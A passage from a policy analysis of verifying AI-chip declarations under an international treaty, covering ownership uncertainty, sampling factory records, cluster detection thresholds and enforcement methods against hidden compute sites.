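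Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so H100-equivalents that might remain untraced after further research as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This offers little reassurance, because a million H100s running at half their 8-bit speed could perform 10^27 operations, the training limit in the two most permissive proposals, in about 12 days. The untraced chips are very unlikely to all be in one place, but ownership data alone can't rule that out.

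The ownership data also have large margins of error. Epoch AI estimates Google's own chips at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one well-known company is larger than the hypothetical million. Estimates of smuggling vary proportionally even more. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A treaty body could do much better with access to factory records, which would give it a list of chip identifiers instead of estimates. Inspectors could then draw their random sample from the manufacturers' list instead of the owners' declarations, and ask the last recorded holder of each sampled chip to produce it. This would test whether the declarations were complete as well as correct, because the sample could include chips that nobody had declared.

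It would work best for new chips. Suppose 1% of older chips had been scrapped without paperwork. Holders would then be unable to produce about 60 chips in a sample of 5,990, and three diverted chips could easily go unnoticed among them.

### What can be checked for each unit

The table compares the three units, assuming that a server or cluster entry doesn't list the chips inside.

| Unit | Is the entry correct? | Is anything missing from the declaration? |
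|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Inspectors can sample identifiers or query chips remotely | Verifiable for new chips using factory records; uncertain for old ones |
| Server | Inspectors can find the machine but must open it to count chips | No reliable world total of servers to compare with |
| Cluster | Inspectors can count the chips and examine their connections | Outside detection works mainly above about 10,000 H100-equivalents |

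A cluster declaration can also use chip records, but only if someone has kept them. Without those records, a verifier who finds no undeclared buildings can't tell whether none exist or some exist but are too small to see.

### Thresholds below the detectable size

The MIRI draft requires states to declare clusters more than 600 times smaller than the sites that outside observers can usually detect. Scher and colleagues say that small clusters are mainly a job for each country's own authorities, who can demand reports, search buildings and question sellers. International verifiers would concentrate on secret projects run by states. The table shows how useful they consider each method for finding clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

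| Method | For a country's own authorities | For other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful |
| Supply-chain records | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | Very useful | No rating |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful | Very useful |
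| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Satellites or power monitoring | No rating | No rating |

This is a good answer for private owners. Most companies and universities would probably obey a legal duty to report, and their reports would make those that didn't easier to find. If sales records showed 5,000 buyers with enough chips to exceed the threshold and 4,900 had declared their chips, investigators would have only 100 buyers to visit.

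A low threshold also makes accidental discoveries more useful. Suppose police investigating stolen electricity find 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse. Under the MIRI draft, this would already be a violation. With a threshold of 10,000, the police would have to show that the owner had used the chips for something prohibited or combined them with others.

The answer is much weaker when the government itself is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect even classified programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, and to employ enough people that someone might talk. That is plausible for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but 100 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in under four months, and a small team could maintain them.

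How much this matters depends on the training limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the size that satellites can usually detect, would need just over three years to perform 10^27 operations. If a treaty set the limit there, other countries would have time to look for the site, although a state could reach the limit sooner by using several sites. Under the MIRI draft, the same site would reach the limit in 28 hours, so other countries would need to notice that the chips were missing before anyone switched them on.
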